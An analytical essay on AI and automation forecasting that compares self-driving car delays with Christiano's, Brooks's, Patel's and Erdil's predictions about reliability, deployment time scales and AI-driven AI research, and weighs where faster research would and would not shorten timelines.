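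The same AI model can do both kinds of work. If it drafts a change to a hospital's database and an engineer reviews the draft, a mistake wastes a few minutes. If it makes the change directly on the live system, it is closer to a driverless car. Companies that stop reviewing an AI's work because it is usually right move it from the first kind of work to the second. Google's employees stopped watching the road in its self-driving cars in 2013 for the same reason.

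Some physical work can also be checked. A camera can inspect a part that a robot has assembled, and the factory can scrap the part if something is wrong. In this respect, robots in fenced-off factories are more like AI that writes code than like self-driving cars. A robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed is more like a self-driving car, because nobody can inspect the lift before it happens. If this argument is right, humanoid robots should become useful in fenced-off factories well before they work unsupervised in homes, provided their hands are good enough for either.

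### Christiano and how unusual driving is

Paul Christiano drew a similar distinction in 2023, when he considered what losing his bets on self-driving cars meant for AI. He wrote that driving depends unusually on vigilance, since most minutes are easy and the main thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and think about their code before anyone uses it, and in many other jobs the exceptional moments are mostly chances to do something good. He thought people who expected reliability to hold back AI everywhere were relying too much on the one example of driving.

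His estimates moved only a little, because it isn't very surprising when one forecast made with 60 percent confidence turns out wrong. But he came to trust certain kinds of scepticism more, and he learned that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is larger than it looks from outside. He expected to find that gap throughout machine learning. After this update, he gave a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

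Mathematics and programming have since developed as he expected. His claim about most jobs is harder to confirm. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that AI tests barely cover the skills they need. Nursing looks more like driving, because a nurse who gives the wrong dose may be unable to correct the mistake. Management lacks the quick checks that helped in mathematics. A bad decision may take a year to show, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out.

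Rodney Brooks's objections to robotaxi companies also apply to other uses of robotics and AI. Even if 99 percent of a job is easy to automate, the company still needs someone for the rest, and it tends not to disclose how often that person steps in. But one remote worker can help many taxis, so a job in which machines need only occasional help can still lose most of its workers. The objections are therefore a better reason to doubt full automation than to doubt large changes in employment.

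In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), a November interview, Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. His 2023 estimate, spread evenly over ten years, was about 3.5 percent a year, so his yearly figure has risen roughly tenfold, though the two forecasts are not for quite the same event. He has been too optimistic about self-driving cars, by two years and eight months on a generous count. An error that long would matter a great deal in a one-year forecast but very little in a forecast for 2033.

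### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks argued that people make bad forecasts because they mix up four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | How long Brooks thinks it takes |
|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype | Months to go from obscurity to the business press |
| Use at large scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
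| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of large-scale use |

Brooks's account of how the mistake happens is convincing. Once an idea works in the laboratory, researchers rush in and announce a major improvement about every six months. People then assume that sales, factories and customer support will develop at the same pace. This is a fair description of the forecasts car companies made in 2016. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks advises readers to "just laugh" when someone with a barely working demonstration promises to change the world in two years.

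In an example from his own career, he and a French team independently published the same idea for robots that make maps in 1985. Small errors in a robot's estimate of its position add up as it moves, but when it recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct that estimate and all the earlier ones. Another pair of researchers improved the mathematics within a year, and hundreds of people then worked on the problem for two decades. The method took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers were making in bulk for other uses, let robots map with cameras at large scale.

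His distinction between the processes is more convincing than his estimates of how long they take. Mobile phones, which are hardware, went from no American subscribers to 109 million in 17 years. Falcon 9 became routine in about 15 years. Generative AI reached most American adults under 65 in less than three years, whereas he estimates 20 or more for software. He can reply that these people only tried a chatbot and didn't rebuild a business around it, but phones in the 1990s might not have met such a demanding definition of "large scale" either.

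The start and end dates are also a matter of choice. Brooks dates the start of neural networks to 1943, which gives a research phase of sixty years, but counting from the methods of 2012 would give about ten. His software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs started in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991. Brooks dates its success to 2012, when Microsoft adopted it, but many websites had already been running on Linux for years.

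One of Brooks's readers suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, and that generative AI might need ten years where the car needed fifty. Brooks replied that the reader wanted to feel special and was making the same "this time is different" mistake as everyone else in his examples. People in most booms do believe their time is different, but Brooks addressed the reader's motives and ignored the head start that ChatGPT got from existing phones and computers.

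The last of the four processes has better support, since AI had caused no large change in employment or output by late 2026. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives a reason to expect delay. The Industrial Revolution needed not only extra horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law and finance at about the same time, and people moving to cities. Intelligent machines would likewise be one part of a much larger change.

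Optimists have a good answer to this. A steam engine couldn't write a contract or redesign a factory, so people had to make all the other changes themselves, at human speed. AI that matched experts in every field could do much of that work too. The fifty-year estimate therefore depends on how capable AI becomes, which the two sides already disagree about.

### Patel, Erdil and AI that does AI research

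The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind on that question during 2026. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The argument starts from mathematics, where AI models have solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. That is a limitation in mathematics because people there mainly want to understand more. Companies doing AI research care much less about understanding. They want to make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure whether a change helps, for example by testing how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. A system that tirelessly tries thousands of ideas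 and borrows from neighbouring fields would suit this work very well, and the better AI it helped build would in turn be better at AI research.

Patel has some evidence that this has begun. METR's staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's figure measures how much it uses AI, so it is weaker evidence of faster progress.

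Patel (2026) expects recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, to speed up progress by much more than a factor of two. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* predicts that AI will fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so research would have to go roughly six times as fast as its average over that period.

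The same interview covers two good objections from readers. Cindy Wu wrote that someone has to define a measure before AI can improve on it, and that turning a vague goal into a measure nobody can cheat is most of the work. Patel answered that several suitable measures already exist, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Improvements first measured on narrow tasks have also proved general. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to translate better. Patel's answer is stronger for progress over the next few years than for progress in skills such as management judgement, for which nobody has a good measure.

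Another reader used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and pointed out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace a video editor. On this view, weak performance in ordinary jobs isn't evidence against the forecast, because AI only needs to become excellent at AI research, which would then produce AI that can do the other jobs. That makes the forecast hard to test until shortly before it comes true.

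Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI will speed up AI research this way, because researchers need chips to test ideas and more ideas don't produce more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, better AI alone will bring roughly ten years of progress in six months, with the supply of chips and data fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

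The history of chips gives Erdil some support. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, which also formed a feedback loop, yet chips improved at a fairly steady percentage rate because each step was harder than the last. But computers did only part of that work. Patel would answer that the loop changes once machines can do all of it, and no past case can show whether that is right.

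Timing may also have affected Patel's forecast. Forecasters in 1991 saw mobile phone growth at its slowest and expected it to stay slow. Patel changed views at the end of AI's fastest three months of progress in mathematics, and may be making the opposite mistake by expecting that pace to continue. But people who assumed that AI progress would return to normal have been wrong every year since 2021.

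The disagreement is also smaller than the ten years between 2030 and 2040 suggest. Patel's date is for a capability, while full automation requires someone to build and install the machines that do every job, including physical jobs. A person could accept both dates if building and installing the machines takes ten years, which would be quick compared with any earlier case.

Both sides have made checkable forecasts for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, and robots that do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Although Erdil thinks full automation is about 14 years away, he expects more from robots next year than most people do. If he is right about the robots, Brooks's date of 2036 would look less safe, though his forecast wouldn't be refuted, because it is about the dexterity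 of robots that customers can actually use.

### Could faster research shorten the slow cases?

If AI speeds up research, the delays caused by software should shrink most. Until about 2020, software was the main obstacle for self-driving cars, so a loop like Patel's would have helped them a lot. Household robots, which lack training data, could benefit too. Kokotajlo expects AI to stop needing so much data fairly quickly once AI research is automated. Companies could then train robots on far fewer examples, perhaps mostly in simulation.

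Other steps, such as making a robot hand durable, take time however clever the researcher is. AI could suggest a thousand finger designs in an afternoon, but someone has to build them and bend them until they break. A company can shorten the wait, but not eliminate it, by testing many fingers at once and bending them faster than normal use would.

Suppose a household robot needs six more years of software research, four years of trials with real machines and two years to build a factory. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 6.6. Making the research instant would save only about another seven months. To shorten the total much further, AI has to reduce the number of trials or help build the factory. It might do both, but a forecast that assumes this depends on those abilities rather than on how fast AI can write software.

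AI could even make it harder to prove that a machine is safe. At their current rate, Waymo's cars in California would take about two years to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But if AI allowed Waymo to release a very different version of its software every month, each version would drive only about 11 million miles there before the next replaced it. Human drivers would have an 89 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, so a month without one would be almost no evidence that the new version was as safe as the last.

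Faster research also wouldn't make people scrap their cars sooner. A company that finished perfect driving software tomorrow could put it in new vehicles and taxis, but most of the 289 million vehicles on American roads lack the sensors and computers to run it.
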